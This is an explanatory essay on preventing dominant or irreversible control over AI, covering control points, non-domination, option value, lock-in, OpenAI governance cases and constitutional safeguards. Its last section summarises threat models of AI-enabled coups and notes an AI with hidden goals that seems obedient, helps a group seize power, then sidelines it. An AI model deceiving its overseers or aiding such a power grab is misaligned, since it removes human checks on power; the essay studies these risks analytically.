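# Designing AI systems so that no one gains dominant or irreversible control

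## Where does control over an AI system sit, and when is it centralised?

Preventing dominant or irreversible control over AI is a problem of both engineering and governance. The aim is to build and run powerful AI so that no person, company, state or machine gains power that others cannot check or take back. Some proposals split authority among several holders, or train a model collectively so that no participant has a full copy. Others replace one powerful system with many limited agents, or grant permissions that somebody can later withdraw. The main alternative is centralised control, which lets a single operator stop, patch and secure a system more easily but makes everything depend on that operator. Discussions often conflate three questions that need separate answers: who can make an AI system act, who can stop the action, and who can undo it.

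### Models, weights and agents

A *model* is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection in a network of simple processing units. In *training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote. In a second stage, developers refine the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

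Running the finished model, called *inference*, also takes chips each time somebody uses it. Most users never handle the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests to a company's servers through an *API* (application programming interface), and they receive only the answers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to operate a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

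### The control points

A *control point* is a place where someone can decide what an AI system does. Six control points matter here, and they roughly follow the stages of building a system.

Part of the control over an AI system sits with whoever holds the chips and data centres used to train it. Governments find this computing power, or *compute*, easier to govern than most other ingredients of AI. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons: compute is detectable (a giant data centre is hard to hide), excludable (a supplier can refuse to sell), quantifiable (an inspector can count the hardware), and concentrated in its supply chain (very few firms make it). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a party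 that holds only the chips can decide whether a training run happens, not what the model learns in it.

Weights give finer control, but a developer who releases them cannot get that control back. Anyone with the full set can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards without being monitored. Even if the weights stay secret, a rival can capture some of the model's value through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Publishing the weights spreads less power than the word "open" suggests, because running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most actors cannot afford (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*).

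The people who choose the training data and the rewards shape how the model will behave in conversations they will never see. Outsiders have little influence over those choices. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that regulators concentrate on deployment and monitoring, and so act after design decisions have already had effects that are difficult to undo. The choices are also hard to inspect, because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, by Stanford HAI's count.

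Access is the point of control that ordinary users encounter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, log them, change the terms or refuse service. API access, which gives companies this control, was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to some 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that this may have been the responsible choice but objects that one private firm made it alone.

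Permission to act is separate from access. An agent that can read a calendar and an agent that can move money may run on identical weights and differ only in the tools and credentials that somebody gave them. Permission is also separate from ownership of the hardware. Stanger describes new laptops powerful enough to run a large model at home, and notes that an agent on such a machine may still operate under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise.

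The last form of control is the power to stop or modify the system. A companion report on agents to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "least privilege" (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) among its design principles, and puts "interruptibility" and "human oversight" under operation. The separation makes sense because limiting what an agent may begin does not give anyone the means to halt it midway. Halting an agent also does not reverse what it has already done, such as sending a payment.

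Control is *centralised* when one party can make decisions at the control points that matter without anyone else's consent, wherever the machines are located. Which points matter depends on the system. A developer may need another firm's chips to build next year's model but still have centralised control over this year's model, because it can already run, change and withdraw that model without asking anyone.

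### Location, ownership and authority

Suppose a company trains one model across ten data centres, each in a different state. Each site keeps a copy of the weights and uses its share of the training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results and apply the same update to every copy before the next round. Although the computation is spread across ten sites, control is centralised because one company chose the data, set the rewards, holds all ten copies and can end the run with an instruction.

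Developers already split training across sites on a smaller scale, and much more of this would be physically possible. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites near American gas plants, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Epoch AI estimated that exchanging updates between the sites would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

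The word "decentralized" in that title can mislead. Kryś and colleagues would call the same arrangement *distributed* training, because a central entity coordinates it. They use *decentralised* only for training on machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They class OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as distributed and INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained over the internet, as decentralised. They expect distributed training to reinforce the leading companies' position, because it lets those companies grow past the limits of any one site's power supply.

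The company that owns AI chips is not always the one that decides how they are used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from the rival developer xAI. xAI owns those chips, but Anthropic decides what to train on them. A developer doesn't always control the machines that run its models, however. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

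OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not own the infrastructure they use. This differs from Stanger's account of the leading laboratories as "centralized three times over", in which the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access. Her conclusion that control is centralised in the laboratories still holds fairly well, because an infrastructure owner can stop a laboratory by declining to renew its lease but cannot direct what it does. The laboratory still makes the training choices and sets the terms for users.

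Governments run into the same confusion when they build data centres at home to be independent. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. Since a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, a data centre on home soil can fall within the reach of foreign law. The estimate is rough because it relies on public announcements up to late 2024, uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and lacks a known operator for 36% of the value. A legal claim is also not the same as control, since, as the researchers stress, much depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) applies a practical test of whether a party can observe the system, make decisions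 about it, validate those decisions and act on them.

### Why a benevolent controller still dominates

Finding a good controller for an AI system is not enough, because other people's freedom would still depend on the controller's permission. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something blocks the option the person wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, so he counted interference with any option: every door has to be open, not just the one the person pushes. Pettit adds that even when every door is open, the choice is unfree if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, because the person can then choose only because the doorkeeper allows it.

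Pettit says that someone *dominates* a person's choice to the extent that they can interfere with it at their own discretion, with little difficulty or danger, whether or not they ever do. *Dominance* over AI, or by means of it, is the same kind of ability to impose one's will on others without a check they can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less. He is better off but hardly freer, because his master has as much power over him as before, and this would still be true if the master's character improved.

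A company would be in the doorkeeper's position if it alone held the weights of a model on which a country's hospitals and courts depend. Even if it had never cut anyone off, on Pettit's account it would already dominate them, because they would have the service tomorrow only if the company still wished to provide it. A check that the controller can bypass does not help them much. Facebook set up an Oversight Board for its content decisions in 2020 and ultimately funded it with more than $200 million, but Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, extends the argument to a well-meaning AI that looks after people as a parent would, and concludes that "no one entity should be in charge", including the AI.

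Someone can hold discretionary power over another person without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however hard she begs. Bob can refuse her, but he does so on her instructions. Philosophers disagree about what keeps such power from being domination. Some say it must be constrained by reliable rules that everyone concerned knows, while others say the affected people must control it themselves. An AI operator with an emergency shutdown power could be bound by such rules without being under the control of the people affected.

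A deeper objection, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is only a grander name for security against interference, so a check on a reliably kind controller would add nothing. Pettit replies that a person with a kind master still has a master. This disagreement affects how we should judge sole control of an AI system. Someone who agrees with Paley should compare the odds that a sole controller goes bad with the odds that divided controllers fail, and may reasonably choose the sole controller. Someone who agrees with Pettit would count sole control as a loss even if the controller behaves well, though perhaps a loss worth accepting, since even republicans generally grant that freedom from domination is not the only good.

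### How concentrated AI is today

No single company controls AI as a whole. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies made 87 and academic institutions working alone made one. OpenAI made the most (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). The list is hand-picked, so it doesn't include every model made that year.

The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used under half. Later median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips for the five, or 38% of Epoch's reference total of 16 million. If slower installation meant that only 12 million were running, their share would be just over half. Epoch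 AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of total AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is even more concentrated by country, with 75% of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China, according to UN panel findings reported in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

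Even in a market with several strong firms, each AI system may still be under one firm's control. Competition provides some check because users can switch to another firm, but it does not divide authority over any particular model. The designs below try to divide that authority or to make a single authority accountable, and they work on different control points.

| Design | Control points it changes | What changes |
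|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Permission to act; power to stop or modify | An action needs approval from several separate holders |
| Collectively trained model | Chips; weights; training choices | Many parties supply the machines, and ideally none can assemble all the weights |
| Society of limited agents | Permission to act | Many agents with narrow powers replace one with broad powers |
| Revocable permissions | Permission to act; power to stop or modify | An authorised party can withdraw a power and keep it withdrawn |
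| Centralised control with outside checks | Power to stop or modify | One operator runs the system, and outsiders can inspect or overrule it |

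## When is a transfer of authority irreversible?

Few transfers of authority are impossible to undo, but they differ in *reversal cost*, the money, time, harm or political effort involved in undoing a decision or withdrawing an authority. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations. In the first month, the hospital could go back to human schedulers within a day, because they still work there. Five years later, it would have to recruit and train new ones while patients waited. The reversal cost would have risen even if the cancellation clause in the software supplier's contract had stayed the same.

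*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal. That cost may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political, and no common unit covers all of these. For example, a court can quash a wrongful conviction at little expense, but it cannot give back the years in prison.

How hard a change is to reverse also depends on how much of the earlier state people want back. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of spilled flour, which is mostly easy to clean up, although the last particle is almost impossible to find. Similarly, a cleared forest may grow back looking much like the old one but with different ecological features, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis.

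An authority is *formally* reversible if the rules allow somebody to withdraw it. It is *effectively* reversible if that person also has the means to withdraw it and can keep it withdrawn. Nobody can be sure beforehand what withdrawal will require. Researchers at Newcastle University who propose reversibility as a principle of political action raise this difficulty, asking how anyone could know at the outset that a policy is irreversible if its consequences are unpredictable.

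### Four kinds of reversal

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible only if society can stop developing and deploying it and can undo its bad outcomes. For an authority, "stopping" can mean withdrawing a permission, removing the person who holds it, or changing the rules that created it. Undoing an action taken under that authority is a fourth kind of reversal, and any of the four can be possible without the others.

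Cancelling an AI agent's access to a bank account does not bring back a payment it has already sent. The bank might also return the money but leave the agent's access in place.

Removing an office-holder changes who has a power but usually leaves the power intact. A new chief executive can sign the same contracts as the old one, and a new AI model running on its predecessor's credentials can make the same payments. A board can also keep its chief executive but take away the power to approve product releases. Sometimes removing the person has no effect on the system. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose code kept running on the Ethereum network after its co-founder was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

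People who can withdraw authority can't always change the rules for granting it. Voters may be able to dismiss a government every four years but have no way to change the electoral law. In software, an administrator may be able to cancel any one agent's permission but not change the vendor's default setting, which grants the permission again at the next update. *Revocability* requires being able to withdraw authority and keep it withdrawn while useful service continues. A hospital that can stop its scheduling system only by cancelling all operations has a useful emergency stop, but its grant of authority is not revocable in this sense.

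A revocable permission can still lead to irreversible harm before anyone withdraws it. Shu and Wei give the chance of at least one irreversible loss in *N* actions as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where each action independently has a probability *p* of contributing to such a loss. With a risk of one in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The independence assumption is doubtful because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Shu and Wei would therefore deny AI systems authority over decisions that are hard to reverse and direct control of critical resources such as weapons and computing clusters, and would let them expand their own powers only with outside approval. They present a theorem that humans keep the greatest control under these conditions. The theorem is nearly circular, since the conditions already withhold the powers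 that matter, but the list of powers to withhold is useful without it.

### The value of being able to change one's mind

Economists worked out the value of reversibility while studying the loss of natural places. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, analyzed irreversible choices, such as developing a wild valley. If the planner will know more later, comparing average benefits makes development look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of choosing after learning more. That value is called *option value*, or "quasi-option value" in much of the environmental literature.

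The same reasoning applies to authority. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run part of its tax administration for two periods. The system is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system gains 10 in each period and a bad one loses 8. Everyone learns which it is at the end of the first period, and the government can then withdraw the authority without loss. The government cares equally about both periods.

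An irrevocable grant is worth 1 per period on average (half of 10 minus half of 8), or 2 in total. If the government waits, it gets nothing in the first period and then grants the authority only if the system is good, which is worth half of 10, or 5. A revocable grant is worth 1 in the first period and the same 5 in the second, or 6 in total. This is 4 more than the irrevocable grant, because the government has a one-in-two chance of avoiding a second loss of 8.

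Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value in the 1974 model as E[max(*B*)] − max(E[*B*]), where *B* stands for the second-period benefits of each choice. The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the average benefit of the best choice made without learning it. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns more can ignore the new information and choose as before. Here the informed choice in the second period is worth 5 and the uninformed one is worth 1, so the formula also gives 4.

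Finance has a related measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that it differs from the environmental measure, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. The environmental measure is the value of learning for someone who has held back, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure is the net gain from holding back. In the tax example, the Dixit–Pindyck measure is only 3, the difference between the value of waiting (5) and that of an irrevocable grant (2).

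These figures depend on two assumptions, costless withdrawal and learning in time. The table shows what happens to each choice when they fail.

| Situation | Irrevocable grant | Wait one period | Revocable grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Withdrawal costs 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Harm continues after withdrawal | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Nobody learns the truth in time | 2 | 1 | 2 |
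| Only using the system reveals the truth | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A withdrawal cost of *c* reduces the value of the revocable grant to 6 − *c*/2, since the government pays it half the time. Above a cost of 2, waiting is better. Above 8, the government would rather put up with a bad system than pay to remove it, so its "revocable" grant is worth no more than an irrevocable one. The third row shows the difference between withdrawing authority and undoing its effects. If a bad system does lasting damage, such as leaking every taxpayer's records, cancelling its authority after the first period saves nothing.

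Revocability is worth nothing without learning, because the government never finds out when to use it. If the government learns the truth in time with probability *q*, revocability is worth 4*q*. This is a serious weakness for AI, since a system might perform well during a trial and badly once it has more power, and the government would then learn very little from the first period.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

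Economists disagree about whether delaying the adoption of a technology helps society learn about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about these risks as time passes, and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only in real use. In that case, delaying adoption also delays learning about the harms, so a regulator who can reverse adoption should often speed it up.

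In the tax example, if the government can learn whether the system is bad only by using it, an irrevocable grant is worth making only when the chance of a bad system is at most 56%. A revocable grant is worth making as long as that chance is below 71%. Between 56% and 71%, the government expects to lose in the first period but accepts the loss in order to find out.

Gans also considers a partial start, in which the government hands over a fraction *x* of the work, harm becomes apparent with probability *x*, and the government can later expand the grant but never shrink it. With the payoffs above, the expected value is 1 + 5*x* − 4*x*², which peaks at about 2.6 when the government hands over five-eighths of the work. An irrevocable pilot of that size is better than both full commitment (2) and waiting (1), but it recovers only a small part of what revocability would provide. For firms adopting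 AI, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) adds that a pilot is worthwhile when the skills it builds will remain useful after the next change of model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, may know more than the regulator, and cares less about the harms or more about the gains than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. With finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. A government that doubts it could take back any authority it hands over could similarly limit how much it hands over each year. The proof assumes that the firm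 cannot break the cap, and enforcing the cap may be the hardest part.

Option value does not always favour caution. The OECD chapter points out that postponing action on climate change lets warming continue, so acting and waiting each involve an irreversible loss. Delaying an AI system that would prevent deaths also involves an irreversible loss. Option value can also be small compared with ordinary disagreements about costs and benefits. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the amount justified depended much more on how the forests were valued.

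### How provisional authority becomes lock-in

In the tax example, the withdrawal cost is the same whenever the government pays it, but in practice it tends to grow with use. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation that relies on an AI system redesigns its other tools around the system's outputs, cuts the staff who used to do the work, and forgets its procedures for exceptions. Each adjustment is sensible, and each makes the next decision to keep the system easier to justify. An authority granted "provisionally", when withdrawing it would have cost little, can therefore become too costly for anyone to choose to withdraw, without any further decision to make it permanent.

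*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change, even if most people affected want to change it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, apply the idea to power that its holders have embedded so deeply that others cannot easily contest or override it. One cause they list is technological dependency, in which AI becomes essential to a society or the alternatives disappear. People who keep a system because they like it are not locked in merely because leaving would be expensive. But satisfied users have little reason to find out whether they could leave, so lock-in may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

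### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it left the non-profit's board in control so that the mission would take priority over investors' returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company. On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

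A law firm that later reviewed Altman's firing concluded that OpenAI's directors had acted within their broad discretion, although it also found that his conduct did not require his removal. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired. The threat was credible because Microsoft, as WRAL TechWire recounts, had already hired Altman.

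Four days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI said it had agreed in principle to his return under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer.

The board could take away Altman's title, but much of his power came from the loyalty of the staff and the support of an investor, which the board did not control. Keeping him out might have destroyed the company. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not come back, though she isn't a neutral witness, because she helped to bring him back. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own choice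 would influence the outcome. If Toner is right, the damage from keeping Altman out depended partly on what people expected others to do. Each employee's threat to leave carried weight because the others were making it too, and if a few prominent people had sided with the board, the damage might have been considerably smaller.

The outcome is weak evidence of whether the board's complaint was justified. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a 2026 deposition in which Murati said Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Some people see the outcome as healthy because employees checked a board that had explained itself poorly. Even on that view, the formal check on the chief executive failed when the board tried to use it, and the employees' check worked although nobody had designed it.

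### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warmer manner. Within about a day Altman said paying subscribers could have it back, and within a week OpenAI had restored it to their menus.

OpenAI could easily reverse its decision to withdraw GPT-4o because it still had the weights and the machines to run them. If it had deleted the weights, it could not have brought the model back, however much users protested. The users were in the opposite position to the board in 2023, because they had no vote and no contractual right to GPT-4o, but their ability to cancel subscriptions and complain in public was enough to get the model restored.

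The users' influence was temporary. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then most people had moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to lose by withdrawing the old one. A right to keep the model would not have weakened as people switched.

The case also matters for safety, because a developer may someday need to withdraw a popular model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o and still found it hard to turn off. But the August withdrawal was an ordinary product decision, and the company might well have held firm in an emergency.

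### Sunset clauses, thresholds and unamendable rules

People who write constitutions have long had to grant powers that later generations might want back. One of their tools is the *sunset clause*, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This means supporters of the power need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise opponents would need a majority to repeal it. In 2001 the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, which forced it to decide whether to keep them. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020.

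*Regular re-authorisation* requires people to decide at set intervals whether to extend a grant of authority. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. This gives each new Congress a chance to attach conditions to the funding, even though nobody expects it to disband the army. The equivalent for an AI agent is a credential that expires every day or month unless a person renews it. If software renews it automatically, nobody is deciding whether the agent should keep its authority.

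Sunset clauses and re-authorisation change who has to act, but they do little to make a transfer easier to reverse. When the authority of the hospital's scheduling system expires, the hospital lacks human schedulers just as if it had cancelled the system, so it will almost certainly renew. It has a real choice only if someone keeps an alternative in working order, for example by having staff schedule operations by hand for one week each year. That costs money every year, even when nobody needs the alternative. The problem is harder with a collective of learning agents, because its members may depend on one another.

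An *amendment threshold* sets how many people must agree to a change in the rules. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. This threshold makes mistakes last longer, but they can still be reversed. The country banned alcohol by amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. In 2023, Anthropic described a threshold for changing the trust that would come to elect a majority of its board. It said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust can check the shareholders only when they are too divided to reach that supermajority.

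An *unamendable clause* protects a rule from any amendment. Germany's constitution protects human dignity, democracy and the federal structure in this way. Even these protections could be reversed, though with difficulty, if the German people adopted a new constitution.

### Entrenching the rules that keep power reversible

Making a rule nearly irreversible can help keep power reversible, because entrenching a rule is different from entrenching an office-holder. A fixed limit on presidential terms removes the option of keeping the same president, but it protects all the later choices that an unremovable president might take away. A clause naming a particular family as rulers forever would be just as rigid but would have the opposite effect.

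A legally unamendable rule can fail in the same way as the OpenAI board's power. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and made that limit unamendable. In 2015 judges of the country's Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term in 2017. Nobody had amended the clause, but it had no effect once the judges declined to enforce it.

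Making everything easy to reverse would let a temporary majority remove safeguards as easily as the powers they restrain. In 2010 the Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote in Hungary and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but only two-thirds to amend any existing provision, including the four-fifths rule. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete that rule, and in 2011 it passed a new constitution alone. The new constitution placed many subjects under laws that later parliaments could change only with a two-thirds vote, which made Fidesz's own choices harder to reverse.

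Hungary's four-fifths rule failed because repealing it did not require a four-fifths vote. The same gap could appear in a company whose charter requires an outside safety audit before each release but lets a simple majority of directors amend the charter. That majority could remove the audit requirement whenever it wanted.

One way to keep a transfer of authority reversible is to make the authority harder to extend than to end. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members and every later one needs 60%, so after the first extension just over 40% of members can end the emergency by withholding consent. An AI system's authority could work similarly, with each renewal requiring wider agreement than the last. But if a hospital or a power grid depended on the system, 41% of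 voters could use a 60% threshold to demand unrelated concessions in return for keeping it on, and the threat would become more effective as dependence grew.

Entrenchment also preserves mistakes, and rules about a fast-changing technology go out of date quickly. For example, a clause requiring special approval for any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power would no longer serve its purpose if developers learned to get the same abilities from much less. Rules about who must approve a new authority, and who may withdraw it, are more likely to still make sense in twenty years.

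## How could AI give one group lasting control, and what would block it?

Honduras's limit on presidential terms stopped working when judges declined to enforce it. A ruler's orders can fail in the same way if the people who have to carry them out refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

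AI might remove this kind of check. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen once AI systems surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills that help people seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation.
2. AI workers could replace those people.
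3. Whoever commands the AI workers then needs nobody else's consent.
4. A group with that much control could use it to stay in control.

This argument is about people who set out to take power. Societies might also lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explores that possibility.

### Rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants would not work for him, a general strike shut down much of Germany, and he gave up after four days. Forethought argues that coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A colonel who thinks the rest of the army won't join a coup has little to gain by starting one.

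But rulers have often found enough willing people. Brown (2026), in *Forcing and detouring*, describes research by Christian Gläßel and Adam Scharpf on officers in Argentina and other dictatorships. Officers whose careers had stalled could try to rescue them by joining a coup, in the hope that the new regime would reward them, or by volunteering for the existing regime's dirty work, such as surveillance and torture. A ruler therefore needs only some ambitious people who have been passed over for promotion, rather than an army of fanatics. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided that other forces didn't intervene.

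So human reluctance is a weaker check than the Moscow and Berlin cases suggest. But a ruler who relies on disappointed officers still has to pay them, find them jobs and worry that they will join the next coup, none of which a ruler with an AI workforce would have to do.

### Could AI workers replace them?

Forethought expects AI companies to be able to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, each working around the clock. AI would also take on physical work if robots became cheap. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025 and that mass production could bring this below $1. Competition would then push armies and governments to automate, even if no one wanted a coup.

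Armies, however, change slowly. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, points out that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate almost all of its equipment, which is mostly offline and under physical guard. Even the "AI-enabled" drones of 2026 need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for around $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and vehicles, and a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of them.

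Steckler is arguing against the idea that AI could seize power for itself, but a president who wanted an army of obedient robots would face the same delays. The objection is a strong reason to expect replacement to be slow, but a weaker reason to think it will never happen. Its examples mostly come from institutions that were in no hurry, and Forethought is concerned with a war or an arms race, which would make them hurry. A plotter also might not need to automate the whole army, since a small automated force might be enough if it controlled the capital. Forethought considers the possibility that a group could build such a force in secret.

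Office work is probably easier to automate than military work such as helicopter maintenance, so a president might have loyal AI systems in the tax office, the prosecution service and the intelligence agencies while the infantry was still human. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power could come about this way, without a coup. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, she says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. Human soldiers could still refuse to fire on a crowd, but their refusal would do little to protect people whom an automated tax office had quietly bankrupted.

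### Would the commander need anyone's consent?

A person who commands AI workers no longer needs the consent of human workers, but may still need the consent of rival companies, courts, legislatures and foreign governments, which could have capable AI too. AI workers also run on chips and electricity that other people supply. Today's world is far from one-party control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to the most powerful systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country.

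For the argument to hold, the group must also either hold a legal position from which it can command a state's AI systems, or have much better AI than everyone else. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company could gain such a lead. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI begins to do AI research and progress speeds up enormously, the same few months will make a much larger difference. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old rate. Cotra worries that law enforcement and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. How likely this is depends on how sudden the speed-up is, which nobody knows.

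The commander also needs the AI to obey, but it might only seem obedient. Forethought warns that a system with hidden goals could help a small group take power and then push the group aside.

### Would the control last?

Insiders such as generals and ministers have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. After an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace these insiders with AI too, including the allies who helped with the coup. Strikes would be much less effective if AI did the work. Forethought adds that the leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future, and that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to control of other countries. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a shorter version of the report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start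 with a coup in the United States.

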